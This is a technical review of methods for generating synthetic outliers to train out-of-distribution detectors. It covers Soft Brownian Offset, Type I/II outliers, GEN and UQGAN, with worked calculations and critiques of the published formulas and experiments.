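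On the crescents, with the settings from the documentation's example, $d^-=0.35$ and $d^+=0.24$, and no early stopping, line 1 might pick the point (0.87, 0.5) on the upper crescent. If line 3 then draws the random direction (−0.6, −0.8) and the noise (−0.2, 0.4), their sum is (−0.8, −0.4), and multiplying by 0.24 gives a step of about (−0.19, −0.10). The new position, (0.67, 0.40), is 0.21 from the upper crescent and farther from the lower one. Because 0.21 is less than 0.35, the loop continues. If the next step is (−0.15, −0.12), the point moves to (0.52, 0.28), which is 0.40 from the upper crescent and 0.48 from the lower one. Both distances exceed 0.35, so the loop ends with an outlier in the gap between the crescents.

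Another walk from the same starting point might go up and end outside the crescents. Over many walks, the outliers collect both around the outside of the data and in the gap, and the user does not have to describe the data's shape.

Because the starting points are chosen at random from the data, denser regions also get more outliers, as Möller and colleagues point out. If one crescent has three times as many points as the other, three times as many walks start there. Rare kinds of data therefore get few outliers around them. A user who wants even coverage could pick a class first and then a point within it.

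HBO cannot place points in a gap that is too narrow for its distance threshold. No point between the two crescents is more than 0.44 from both, so with $d^-=0.45$ a walk that enters the gap has to continue until it leaves. Early stopping relaxes this restriction. In the plots of Möller and colleagues, outliers appear in such gaps only when the softness $\sigma$ is above 0.

### The stopping rule does not match its description

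The printed formula for the probability of stopping early is

$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(\dfrac{d^*+d^-}{\sigma\,d^-\,\kappa}\right)},$$

where the softness $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\kappa$ is a constant. Möller and colleagues propose $\kappa=7$ so that $\rho$ is close to 1 when $d^*=0$. It isn't. With full softness, $\sigma=1$, the exponent at distance 0 is $1/7$, and

$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+e^{1/7}}\approx0.46.$$

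At the threshold, where $d^*=d^-$, the exponent is $2/7$ and the probability $\rho$ is 0.43. The probability hardly depends on the distance, although the formula should produce a falling S-shaped curve. With $\sigma=0.5$, it falls only from 0.43 to 0.36. Choosing another positive $\kappa$ does not help, because the exponent is always positive, which keeps $\rho$ below one half.

The formula does behave as intended when $\sigma$ approaches 0. The exponent then grows without limit and $\rho$ goes to 0, which gives HBO.

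A value of $\rho$ close to 1 at distance 0 would also be a strange choice for the algorithm as printed. Line 5 stops the walk and keeps the point with probability $\rho$, so a step that landed on the data would nearly always end the walk there. Möller and colleagues call $\rho$ a "rejection likelihood", which suggests that the sampler instead rejects points close to the data and keeps walking. A value near 1 at distance 0 makes sense under that reading, but then the printed algorithm stops in the wrong case.

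The documentation explains how to set the softness, but neither it nor the package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, gives the formula. The printed rule may therefore differ from the rule used for the published results. Anyone who wants a guaranteed distance from the data can avoid this issue by setting the softness to 0.

### How long is one step?

The offset $d^+$ looks like the length of a step, but the steps are longer than that, and the difference grows with the dimension. Write $v=s/\lVert s\rVert$ for the random direction, so that the step is $d^+(v+n)$. Its squared length is

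$$(d^+)^2\big(\lVert v\rVert^2+2\,v\cdot n+\lVert n\rVert^2\big).$$

The direction $v$ has length 1, so the first term is 1. The middle term averages to zero, because the noise $n$ has mean zero and does not depend on $v$. The last term is a sum of $D$ squared standard Gaussian numbers, each with an average of 1, so it averages to $D$. The root-mean-square length of a step is therefore

$$d^+\sqrt{1+D}.$$

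This makes a large difference to the settings that Möller and colleagues and the package documentation use:

| Data | $D$ | $d^-$ | $d^+$ | Step length | Step length ÷ $d^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents (documentation example) | 2 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 1.2 |
| Cyclist paths | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| Cyclist paths | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Cyclist paths | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
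| Sine waves | 20 | 2 | 2 | 9.2 | 4.6 |

A step is at most about twice the threshold in the two-dimensional examples, but more than four times the threshold in the 20-dimensional sine-wave experiment. Most steps in that experiment are between 7.6 and 10.5 long, and fewer than one in a billion is shorter than 2.

A long step could land near another data point, but this is very unlikely in 20 dimensions. If the codes are roughly standard Gaussian, the step moves a typical code from about 4.5 to about 10.2 from the origin, far outside the data. If the codes occupy only a few of the 20 dimensions, most of the step is in directions that contain no data. Either way, the walk almost always ends after one step, well past the threshold.

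Setting $d^+=d^-/\sqrt{1+D}$, or 0.44 in the sine-wave case, makes a typical step as long as the threshold. Another option is to leave the noise out of the step and use $\gamma(1,0)$, whose length is exactly 1 in any dimension. To stop close to the threshold, the walk needs even shorter steps, and many more of them. Independent steps partly cancel, so the typical displacement after $k$ steps is only $\sqrt k$ times the length of one step. If steps are a tenth as long as the threshold, it takes about 100 of them to cover that distance, and each requires another search for the nearest data point.

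The threshold $d^-$ needs checking because new ID data also lie some distance from the training codes. If 2,000 codes filled a standard Gaussian in 20 dimensions, a new ID code would typically lie more than 3 from its nearest neighbour, so a threshold of 2 would count ordinary data as outliers. The codes of simple data, such as sine waves, probably fill far fewer dimensions and lie closer together. These distances are easy to measure by encoding held-out ID examples and finding the nearest training code to each, and $d^-$ can then be set larger than nearly all of them.

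### Sine waves

Möller and colleagues tested the samplers on artificial data for which they knew the true distribution. They generated 2,000 noisy sine waves, with frequencies drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and trained a VAE with 20 latent dimensions on them. Each sampler produced 2,000 outliers. GHO used a radius of 9 and a noise level of 0.8. HBO and SBO used the settings in the table above, with softness 0 for HBO and 1 for SBO.

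The researchers had written the wave generator themselves, so they could also make an ideal set of outliers by choosing frequencies only from the tails of the distribution. They used this set as a standard of comparison, though nobody has such a set for real data.

For each set of outliers, they trained a detector to tell the outliers from the ID waves, and they repeated this 100 times. They measured performance by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are outliers) and recall (the share of outliers that are flagged). The F1 score was 2% lower with GHO and 1% lower with either HBO or SBO than it was for the detector trained on ideal outliers.

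Synthetic outliers appeared almost as good as ideal ones, but Möller and colleagues describe the test only briefly. They call the ideal outliers the "ground truth", which suggests that every detector was tested on those. But they also mention splitting the data 9:1 into training and test sets, which could mean that each detector was tested on outliers from its own sampler. In that case, a high score would show only that the outliers were easy to tell from the data. They also report only relative scores, so a detector's actual error rate could be high or low.

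Their other measurement compares the sets of waves directly. They used the Wasserstein distance, with dynamic time warping (DTW) as the measure of difference between two waves. DTW stretches and squeezes the time axis until the two curves match as well as possible, and then adds up the remaining differences. Scaled so that the largest distance is 1, the results were:

| | ID data | Ideal outliers | GHO | SBO |
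|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal outliers | 0.375 | | | |
| GHO | 0.818 | 0.976 | | |
| SBO | 0.835 | 1.000 | 0.230 | |
| HBO | 0.761 | 0.948 | 0.204 | 0.026 |

The synthetic outliers are about twice as far from the data as the ideal outliers are. They are even farther from the ideal outliers than from the data. The HBO and SBO sets are nearly identical, although one used no early stopping and the other used the maximum.

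The length of the steps would explain all of this. If the first step nearly always overshoots the threshold, the loop ends there with or without early stopping. HBO and SBO then draw from practically the same distribution, whatever stopping rule the code used, and both put their outliers much farther out than a threshold of 2 suggests. This also fits the similarity to GHO, whose shell has a typical radius of $\sqrt{9^2+0.8^2\times20}\approx9.7$ by the same calculation as for the steps. That is close to the 10.2 that one oversized step gives, so all three samplers may have produced a shell of about the same size.

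This is an inference from the printed algorithm and settings, and Möller and colleagues do not discuss the step length. If it is correct, a rerun with $d^+=0.4$ should place the outliers closer to the data and make the HBO and SBO sets differ more. The decoder could also explain part of the result, since it may turn very different unfamiliar codes into similar waves that resemble nothing in the data.

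DTW may make the ideal outliers look closer to the data than they are, because they differ from the data only in frequency and DTW removes part of that difference by stretching the time axis. DTW also violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. In these results, the distances from the ID data to HBO and from HBO to SBO add up to 0.787, which is less than the direct distance of 0.835 from the ID data to SBO. The difference between HBO's distance from the ID data (0.761) and SBO's (0.835) is therefore weak evidence that SBO places its outliers farther out, and softness should, if anything, bring them closer.

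Möller and colleagues consider SBO the most promising of the three samplers because its outliers are the farthest from all the other sets. That is a poor reason, since they say they want outliers close to the data. They do note that all three samplers placed points farther out than the ideal set.

### Cyclists

The cyclist study demonstrates the walk better because its latent space has only two dimensions and its steps are short. Two cameras at a research junction tracked the heads of passing cyclists and recorded 1,032 paths. Möller and colleagues trained the VAE on 715 of them, ran SBO with softness 0.5 and three thresholds, and plotted the decoded paths on a map of the junction.

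With $d^-=1$, the paths differed clearly from real ones. Möller and colleagues think these paths are probably less realistic, for example because a path might cross a building. With $d^-=0.1$ and $d^-=0.5$, the paths looked more realistic, and Möller and colleagues consider these the valuable ones for testing prediction software.

Some of the paths at 0.1 may not be outliers. If 715 codes follow a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, a code is typically about 0.05 from its nearest neighbour in the middle of the cloud and about 0.13 at two standard deviations from the centre. A new point 0.1 away from the data would then be no more isolated than many real paths. Of the three settings, 0.5 looks like the best compromise.

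Making this choice requires looking at the results, because the sampler has no map of the junction and the same latent step may bend one path slightly and send another through a wall. Möller and colleagues judged the paths by eye and did not run a prediction program on them, so the study shows that the threshold controls how unusual the paths are, but not whether such paths expose errors in such a program.

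In the study, thresholds of 0.5 and 1 gave visibly different paths, but under the printed algorithm the paths should have been almost the same. With softness 0.5, the printed formula gives each step a 36% to 43% chance of ending the walk, so only about 1% of walks would last beyond ten steps. After ten steps of 0.17, the typical displacement is 0.55, so hardly any walk would get as far as 1. Either the code used another stopping rule, or its steps were longer than the printed algorithm implies.

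Möller and colleagues conclude from their experiments that a good representation of the data is critical. They suggest using autoencoders better suited to time series, and latent spaces where distances reflect how similar the original data are, like the flat latent manifolds of Chen and colleagues. They also hope to extend the method from paths to the full body poses of cyclists and pedestrians, with separate conditions for motion states such as walking and turning so that the outliers stay believable.

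### Later samplers

*Free Lunch for Generating Effective Outlier Supervision* (2023) cites SBO. Several newer methods, like SBO, start from the data and check the generated points against them. In *Out-of-Distribution Data Generation for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Industrial Systems* (2023), Kafunah, Verma and colleagues generate outliers for a system that diagnoses faults in steel plates. They draw the outliers from a data manifold learned by a deep generative model and use the ID data as a reference during generation to keep them realistic. *Beyond Empirical Support* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to selected latent points and measures how poorly the data support each candidate.

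The method that Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose is the closest to SBO. It works with the features of a classifier, on the surface of a sphere, and does not decode the outliers. Each walk starts halfway between two neighbouring classes, so it begins in the kind of gap that HBO cannot use when the threshold is too large. A random push starts each move, as in SBO, but the gradient of a distance score then steers it away from the data. For a point $z$ and two classes $a$ and $b$, the score is

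$$\tfrac12\big(\lVert z-z_{a(k)}\rVert+\lVert z-z_{b(k)}\rVert\big),$$

where $z_{a(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest example of class $a$ and $z_{b(k)}$ that of class $b$. Using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the nearest makes the score less sensitive to a single stray data point.

Since moving away from two classes can lead into a third, Li and Zhang's method also estimates the density of the ID data at each new position and rejects the move if the density is much higher than at the starting point. SBO has no such test, so a step may land in the middle of another class, and later steps then have to move the point out again. Li and Zhang also keep the positions from every round of the walk, which gives them outliers at a range of distances, whereas SBO keeps only the last position.

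They describe their method as the first to generate outliers with Markov chains, which are random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. The SBO walk is technically also a Markov chain, because each new position is the previous one plus an independent random step. Their method uses the chain to favour positions with a high distance score, while SBO chooses its steps without regard to distance and uses distance only as a stopping criterion.

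## How can outliers follow the edge of the data, or be learned by a network?

Soft Brownian Offset finds the edge of the data by trial and error, with a nearest-neighbour search after every step. Vernekar and colleagues instead describe the edge with a formula and place outliers on it directly. Another option is to train a network to produce outliers at a useful distance from the data. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models* (Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to set the amount of noise added to each latent code, and Oberdiek and colleagues train one to generate the codes directly.

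A trained generator can easily miss part of the edge, as Lee and colleagues' generator did on three-dimensional data. It had traced the whole edge of an earlier toy dataset, but Vernekar and colleagues point out that Lee and colleagues had already trained the classifier that guided it on outliers close to the data. The classifier therefore already contained the information that the generator was supposed to find.

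### Two directions away from the data

Vernekar and colleagues assume that each class lies near its own surface in input space, with almost empty space between the surfaces. An outlier can then differ from the data in two ways. Type I outliers lie close to a surface but not on it. Type II outliers lie on a surface, just beyond the part that real data occupy. A 7 with a stranger slant than anyone writes would be Type II, and an ordinary 7 with faint specks around it would be Type I. (Oberdiek and colleagues use the two labels the other way round.)

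The method uses a conditional VAE to model one surface per class. The encoder and decoder both receive the class label along with their usual input. The label determines which digit to draw, so the code only has to describe its style. The codes of 3s and 7s can therefore occupy the same region of the latent space. The codes have 8 numbers for MNIST and 10 for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing.

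### An ellipsoid around each class

For Type II outliers, the method fits one Gaussian to the codes of each class, with mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$. It then draws codes evenly from the surface

$$(z-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\hat\mu)=r^2$$

and decodes them. The square root of the left-hand side is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far $z$ is from the mean relative to the spread of the data in that direction. The radius $r$ is the distance that contains 95% of the class's training codes.

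Suppose the codes have two numbers, a mean of $(0,0)$ and the covariance matrix

$$\hat\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two numbers tend to rise and fall together, so the cloud of codes stretches along the diagonal. For an exact Gaussian in two dimensions, $r\approx2.45$, and the surface is an ellipse that reaches 3.10 from the centre along the diagonal and 1.55 across it. The points $(2,2)$ and $(2,-2)$ are at the same straight-line distance from the centre, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.24 and 4.47, so the first point lies inside the ellipse and the second lies outside it.

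To draw a point on the ellipse, take a random direction $u$ of length 1 and compute $\hat\mu+rAu$, where $AA^\top=\hat\Sigma$. With

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad u=(0.6,-0.8),$$

the result is about $(1.47,-0.69)$. This shortcut puts slightly too many points near the pointed ends, so strictly even coverage needs a correction.

The 95% rule adapts the radius to the number of dimensions. For a standard Gaussian, the radius is 3.9 in 8 dimensions and 5.6 in 20. Möller and colleagues use a much larger radius, 9, for their shell around 20-dimensional codes. The 95% rule also leaves 5% of the real codes outside the ellipsoid, so about 3,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training digits have codes farther out than the Type II outliers of their own class. The classifier has to accept these digits while rejecting decoded points that are less extreme, at least by this measure.

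### When one Gaussian does not fit

The ellipsoid follows the edge of the data only if the codes of each class form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. Vernekar and colleagues consider this assumption fair because they fit a separate Gaussian to each class, and they take the improvement in detection as further support. The improvement is weak evidence, because outliers can help a detector even if they follow the edge poorly.

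The upper crescent from the scikit-learn example shows how a fitted Gaussian can misplace outliers. Suppose a class's codes lie evenly along this half circle of radius 1, centred on $(0,0)$. The fitted Gaussian has its mean at $(0,0.64)$, in the hollow under the arch. Its 95% ellipse extends from −1.62 to 1.62 horizontally and from −0.07 to 1.34 vertically. The ellipse cuts through the crescent near both tips, passes 0.34 above the top of the arch, and runs below the hollow, up to 1 from the data. No Type II outlier lands inside the hollow, although the hollow contains no data.

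The VAE's prior makes such shapes less likely by pulling the codes of each class towards a Gaussian. A class with two styles, like 7s with and without a crossbar, could still form two clusters with a gap between them. The ellipsoid would surround both clusters, so outliers sampled from it would miss the gap. A developer could fit several Gaussians per class, but would then have to discard outliers from one ellipsoid that fall inside another.

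### A step at right angles to the data

Type I outliers start from a real image $x$ and do not pass through the decoder. The method uses the decoder only to find directions that lead away from the data's surface. Let $J$ be the decoder's Jacobian at the code of $x$. The columns of $J$ together span all directions along the surface. A direction $v$ is at right angles to the surface if it is at right angles to every column, which means

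$$J^\top v=0.$$

The set of all such vectors is the left null space of $J$. The outlier is

$$\tilde x=x+\beta v,$$

where $v$ is a random vector of length 1 from this null space and $\beta$ is the length of the step. Vernekar and colleagues draw $\beta$ evenly between 0.1 and 1 for each outlier. The code of $x$ is the mean of its encoded distribution, without the usual noise.

For example, the outputs of the toy decoder $g(z_1,z_2)=(z_1,z_2,z_1^2)$ form a curved sheet in three dimensions. At the code $(2,0)$, the output is $(2,0,4)$, and the columns of $J$ are $(1,0,4)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The vector $(-4,0,1)$ is at right angles to both. A step of length $\beta=0.5$ from the output along this vector gives the outlier $(1.51,0,4.12)$, which is 0.5 from the sheet. A step of the same length along $(1,0,4)$ gives $(2.12,0,4.49)$, which is almost exactly on the sheet because $2.12^2\approx4.49$.

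An MNIST image has 784 numbers and its code has 8, so the null space has at least 776 dimensions. Covering all of them takes many outliers per image, but the authors found that a few were enough in practice.

### How much does the null space matter?

When the null space is this large, choosing a direction from it differs little from choosing one at random. A random direction in 784 dimensions has, on average, 8/784 (about 1%) of its squared length along an 8-dimensional surface and the other 99% at right angles to it. If $v$ is equally likely to point anywhere in the null space, Type I outliers for MNIST are therefore almost the same as digits with random noise added. In the three-dimensional toy example, a random direction has on average two thirds of its squared length along the sheet, so choosing from the null space matters much more there.

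The noise is also faint. A step of length $\beta$ changes a pixel by about $\beta/28$ on average, where black is 0 and white is 1. At $\beta=1$ this is 0.036, or about 9 on the 0–255 grey scale of an ordinary image file. At $\beta=0.1$ it is less than 1 on that scale.

Vernekar and colleagues observe that Type I outliers mostly change the background and leave the digit alone. They attribute this to the data's low variance in directions at right angles to the surface. A simpler reason may be that most of an MNIST image is background. Either way, a classifier could learn to reject any image whose background is not perfectly black. Hendrycks and colleagues had a similar problem with noisy images, where the classifier memorised the noise pattern.

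Real digits do not lie exactly on the decoder's surface either. Even the best code for $x$ usually leaves an error $x-g(z)$, which satisfies $J^\top(x-g(z))=0$ and so is at right angles to the surface, like the step. If a digit is already 3 units from the surface, a further step of 1 in an unrelated direction puts the outlier $\sqrt{3^2+1^2}\approx3.2$ units away. An error of 3 means that a typical pixel is wrong by about 0.11, which is plausible for a code of only 8 numbers. Distance from the surface then hardly separates Type I outliers from real digits, and the classifier must use the kind of error instead.

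Finally, the method trains a classifier on the real data and both types of outlier, with an extra class for the outliers. In most of the tests, the probability of this extra class measures how unusual an example is.

### Learning how much noise to add

Both $\beta$ and the 95% radius fix the distance in advance. Sensoy and colleagues want to learn it instead. Their method, GEN (generative evidential neural network), starts from the VAE's code $z$ of a training image and adds noise:

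$$\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,G(z)),\qquad \bar x=g(z+\varepsilon).$$

The generator $G$ is a small network that sets the amount of noise for each code. A demonstration notebook of the same title, *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models*, shows that $G$ outputs one standard deviation per latent dimension, so it can add a lot of noise in one dimension and little in another.

Two further networks, called discriminators, guide the generator. The latent discriminator $D_z$ estimates the probability that a code is real and not perturbed, and the image discriminator $D_x$ does the same for images. Each one trains on real and generated examples:

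$$\max_{D_z}\ \log D_z(z)+\log\big(1-D_z(z+\varepsilon)\big),\qquad \max_{D_x}\ \log D_x(x)+\log\big(1-D_x(\bar x)\big).$$

The generator maximises the average of

$$\underbrace{\log D_z(z+\varepsilon)}_{\text{closeness}}+\underbrace{\log\big(1-D_x(\bar x)\big)}_{\text{separation}}.$$

The closeness term is high when the latent discriminator classifies perturbed codes as real, so the generator and this discriminator have opposing objectives, as in a standard generative adversarial network. The separation term is high when the image discriminator correctly classifies the decoded images as generated, so the generator shares an objective with that discriminator.

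Some made-up probabilities show how the terms balance. With almost no noise, both discriminators might do no better than guessing, so both probabilities are 0.5 and the objective is $\log0.5+\log0.5\approx-1.39$. With far too much noise, both discriminators easily recognise the outlier, and if both probabilities are 0.01, the objective is $-4.61-0.01=-4.62$. With moderate noise, the latent discriminator might give 0.4 and the image discriminator 0.05, for a total of $-0.92-0.05=-0.97$, the best of the three.

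The VAE keeps training alongside the generator, and its loss includes the latent discriminator's objective. The encoder therefore learns to adjust the latent space so that perturbed codes are easier to recognise, while the generator learns to make them harder to recognise.

### A loophole in the objective

The example assumes that decoded images look real when there is no noise, but a VAE's output is usually blurred. Because the image discriminator compares generated images with original photographs or scans, not with their reconstructions, it could recognise decoded images by their blur alone. If it gives them a probability of 0.01 even at zero noise, the objective there becomes $\log0.5+\log0.99\approx-0.70$, which is better than $-0.97$. The generator would then do best by adding no noise, and the "outliers" would be blurred copies of the training data.

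The examples that Sensoy and colleagues show look different from both the originals and their reconstructions, so training on MNIST did not simply end in this state. The risk is greater for complex images, which a VAE blurs more. Giving reconstructions instead of originals to the image discriminator would remove the difference in blur, so the separation term would depend on the effect of the noise.

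The notebook also differs from a standard VAE because its loss penalises large codes but leaves out the part of the divergence that favours wider encoder noise. The encoder can therefore shrink its noise to almost nothing, which makes the model more like the regularised autoencoders of Ghosh and colleagues. This may give sharper images, but training then does less to make the decoder change smoothly around the training codes, where the generator adds its noise.

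Neither discriminator accounts for class, which is another weakness. A perturbed 4 could land among the codes of the 9s and decode to a good 9, and the latent discriminator would accept its code as real. The separation term discourages such cases because the image looks real, but only on average. Unlike Soft Brownian Offset, GEN does not check each outlier before using it.

### From outliers to missing evidence

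GEN uses its outliers to train an evidential classifier, which reports how much support it has for each class as well as which class is most likely. The classifier has one output $f_k(x)$ per class, and each output works as a separate yes-or-no classifier. With $P_k$ for the distribution of class $k$, $P_{\text{out}}$ for that of the generated outliers, and $\sigma(f)=1/(1+e^{-f})$, the main loss is

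$$-\sum_k\Big(\mathbb E_{x\sim P_k}\big[\log\sigma(f_k(x))\big]+\mathbb E_{x\sim P_{\text{out}}}\big[\log(1-\sigma(f_k(x)))\big]\Big).$$

With equal numbers of real and generated examples, the best possible output satisfies

$$\sigma(f_k(x))=\frac{P_k(x)}{P_k(x)+P_{\text{out}}(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad e^{f_k(x)}=\frac{P_k(x)}{P_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

The exponential of the output therefore estimates how many times more common the input is among real examples of the class than among outliers. Sensoy and colleagues call this ratio the evidence, $e_k=e^{f_k(x)}$. Where outliers are common and real examples are rare, the evidence is close to zero.

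The classifier then adds 1 to the evidence for each class, $\alpha_k=e_k+1$, and uses the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities. If there is no evidence, every $\alpha_k$ is 1 and all sets of probabilities are equally likely. The average probability of class $k$ and the overall uncertainty are

$$\hat p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac KS,\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^K\alpha_k.$$

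Suppose the classifier sees a clear 7 and outputs 4 for 7 and −5 for each of the other nine digits. The evidence for 7 is $e^4\approx54.6$, and the total for the others is 0.06. This gives $S\approx64.7$, a probability of 0.86 for 7 and an uncertainty of 0.15. For an outlier, the output for 7 might be −2 and the others −5. Softmax would still give 7 a probability of 0.69, because it depends only on the differences between outputs. The evidential classifier gives 7 a probability of 0.11, close to the 0.10 of a random guess, and an uncertainty of 0.98.

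Outliers too close to the data make the classifier unsure about ordinary digits. If outliers are as common as real 7s around some real 7, the ratio is 1, so the evidence for 7 is only 1. With no evidence for the other digits, the probability of 7 is then $2/11\approx0.18$.

A second loss term penalises evidence for wrong classes. For a training image of class $k$, it removes $\alpha_k$ and measures how far the remaining parameters are from the no-evidence case. The penalty has weight $1-\hat p_k$, so it is strongest when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability.

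The notebook applies the main loss more narrowly than the printed formula does. An outlier made from a 4 trains only the output for 4, so even if it looks somewhat like a 9, this term doesn't train the output for 9 to reject it.

Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, tested how training with outliers affects evidential classifiers. They first trained 90 networks on MNIST with an older evidential method that uses no outliers and relies on the penalty for misleading evidence. They then compared the uncertainty for each digit with the share of that digit's images that the network classified correctly. The correlation was −0.998, so the uncertainty mainly reflected which digits were hard to classify. With GEN, the correlation was −0.49. They attribute the difference to the outliers, which let a network learn when to assign low evidence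 by training on unfamiliar inputs, and not just from its mistakes. They did not apply GEN to text, because its way of generating outliers does not transfer easily.

### A generator for every class

Oberdiek and colleagues' UQGAN also combines closeness in the latent space with separation in input space. Unlike GEN, it treats each class separately and generates new codes instead of adding noise to existing ones.

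The method starts with a plain autoencoder that also receives the class label. Its output is sharper than a VAE's, which narrows the loophole in GEN's objective because blur is less useful for telling generated images from real ones. The codes have 32 numbers for MNIST and 128 for larger colour images. After training the autoencoder, the researchers freeze it.

The generator turns random numbers $\xi$ and a class label $y$ into a latent code, and the frozen decoder turns the code into an image:

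$$\tilde z=G(\xi,y),\qquad \tilde x=g(\tilde z,y).$$

A network called the critic scores codes instead of estimating a probability. Its training raises the scores of real codes of class $y$ and lowers those of generated ones, with a penalty that keeps the scores from changing too steeply. The generator minimises the average of

$$-D_z(\tilde z\mid y)-\lambda_{\text{cl}}\log C(\text{out}\mid\tilde x,y)+\lambda_RL_R.$$

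The first term is low when the critic gives the generated code a high score, so it keeps outliers close to real codes of the class. In the second term, $C(\text{out}\mid\tilde x,y)$ is the classifier's probability that the decoded image does not belong to class $y$. Raising this probability lowers the term and separates the outlier from the class. The third term spreads the outliers around the class.

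The classifier thus takes the place of GEN's image discriminator. It has one yes-or-no output per class. For a real image $x$ of class $y$ and a generated image $\tilde x$ for the same class, with equally common classes, its loss is

$$-\log C(\text{in}\mid x,y)-\frac{\lambda_{\text{real}}}{n-1}\sum_{y'\ne y}\log C(\text{out}\mid x,y')-(1-\lambda_{\text{real}})\log C(\text{out}\mid\tilde x,y),$$

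where $n$ is the number of classes. A real 7 teaches the output for 7 to accept it and the other outputs to reject it. A generated 7 teaches only the output for 7 to reject it. The researchers set $\lambda_{\text{real}}$ to 0.6, so real images of other classes have slightly more influence than generated ones.

This arrangement solves the problem of a perturbed 4 that becomes a good 9. The generated image only has to be outside its own class, so Oberdiek and colleagues call it "out-of-class" rather than out-of-distribution. A good 9 is a valid out-of-class example for 4, and using it does not make the classifier reject real 9s.

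### Unfamiliar or ambiguous?

UQGAN gives separate scores for images that belong to no class and for images that could belong to several. The classifier first adjusts each output to allow for the greater number of other classes:

$$\tilde C(\text{in}\mid x,y)=\frac{C(\text{in}\mid x,y)}{C(\text{in}\mid x,y)+(n-1)\,C(\text{out}\mid x,y)}.$$

With ten classes, an output of 0.99 becomes 0.92, while 0.9 becomes 0.5. For equally common classes, dividing the adjusted outputs by their sum gives the class probabilities $\hat p(y\mid x)$. The entropy of these probabilities measures ambiguity, and the unfamiliarity score is

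$$1-\sum_y\tilde C(\text{in}\mid x,y)\,\hat p(y\mid x).$$

If all ten outputs are 0.1, each adjusted output is 0.012 and the unfamiliarity score is 0.99. A clear digit scores close to 0.

The separation is incomplete, because an ambiguous digit scores lower than a true outlier but still much higher than a clear digit. Oberdiek and colleagues prove that, without generated examples and with unlimited data, the adjusted outputs approach the true class probabilities. For a scrawl that is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, both outputs would therefore be 0.5, and the unfamiliarity score would be $1-(0.25+0.25)=0.5$. Generated examples take some weight away from the real images of other classes. At $\lambda_{\text{real}}=0.6$, the score falls to 0.375 if no generated examples lie near the scrawl.

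### Spreading outliers by angle

GEN's outliers start from every training image, but a generator that makes codes from random numbers may keep producing them on one side of a class. UQGAN counters this with an angular regulariser, an extra loss for outliers that lie in similar directions. For a real code $z$ and $N$ generated codes of the same class, let $\theta_{ij}$ be the angle at $z$ between generated codes $i$ and $j$. The loss is

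$$\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}-\log\frac{\theta_{ij}}{\pi}.$$

Two codes on opposite sides of $z$ form an angle of $\pi$ and have a loss of 0. The loss grows without limit as the angle shrinks. $L_R$ is the average loss over all real codes and classes.

In two dimensions, four generated codes above, below, left and right of $z$ form four pairs at 90° and two at 180°, so the average loss is $4\times0.69/6\approx0.46$. If the four codes are instead spaced 10° apart on one side of $z$, the average is 2.48. The logarithm also prevents the generator from making two tight clusters on opposite sides, because the pairs within each cluster would have a very high loss.

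The angle does not depend on the distance from $z$, so the loss encourages even coverage without pushing outliers farther away. The angle also does not depend on the scale of the codes, which a plain autoencoder does not constrain. Oberdiek and colleagues suspect that this is why the angle worked better than the ordinary distance measures they tried.

Angles are less informative in high dimensions. In 128 dimensions, two random directions are usually within about 5° of a right angle. Codes scattered at random already have an average loss of about 0.69, and a large set can hardly get below that. The regulariser clearly improved results on MNIST, where the researchers gave it a weight of 32, but the improvement was less clear on CIFAR-10, where they used a weight of 1. They attribute the weaker result to the larger latent space.

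In two dimensions, the generator can follow shapes that a single ellipsoid cannot fit. On the interlocking crescents, it surrounded each class with outliers tightly enough for the classifier to mark the gap between them as unfamiliar. When the researchers made the crescents noisier, so that they nearly touched, the classifier marked the gap as less unfamiliar and more ambiguous.

### Closeness, separation and the settings behind them

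| | Type I | Type II | GEN | UQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Real image | Gaussian fitted to a class | Code of a real image | Random numbers and a class label |
| Main assumption | The decoder's surface follows the data | The codes of each class form one ellipsoid | Similar codes mean similar images | Similar codes within a class mean similar images |
| Keeps outliers close | Upper limit of $\beta$ | 95% radius | Latent discriminator | Critic |
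| Keeps outliers separate | Lower limit of $\beta$ | 95% radius | Image discriminator | Classifier |
| Main settings | Range of $\beta$ | Share of codes inside | Code length, weights of the two terms | Code length, $\lambda_{\text{cl}}$, $\lambda_R$, $\lambda_{\text{real}}$ |

A learned distance still depends on the developer's choices. GEN gives closeness and separation equal weight, which is itself a choice. Doubling the weight on separation would push outliers farther out. UQGAN makes this choice explicit through $\lambda_{\text{cl}}$, which Oberdiek and colleagues set to 2 for MNIST and 4 for CIFAR-10. Higher values slightly improved classification of real images but made the detector worse. Performance also fell sharply when they set $\lambda_{\text{real}}$ to 0 or 1, so the classifier needs both real images of other classes and generated images.

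The formula-based method is easier to inspect. A developer can calculate where the Type II outliers will be and change the radius without retraining the VAE. With GEN and UQGAN, the distance results from several networks that train against each other, and it can shift during training. Oberdiek and colleagues also had numerical problems when they ran GEN with many classes, because the evidence values exploded. GEN calculates evidence with an exponential, so an output of 100 already gives evidence of about $10^{43}$.

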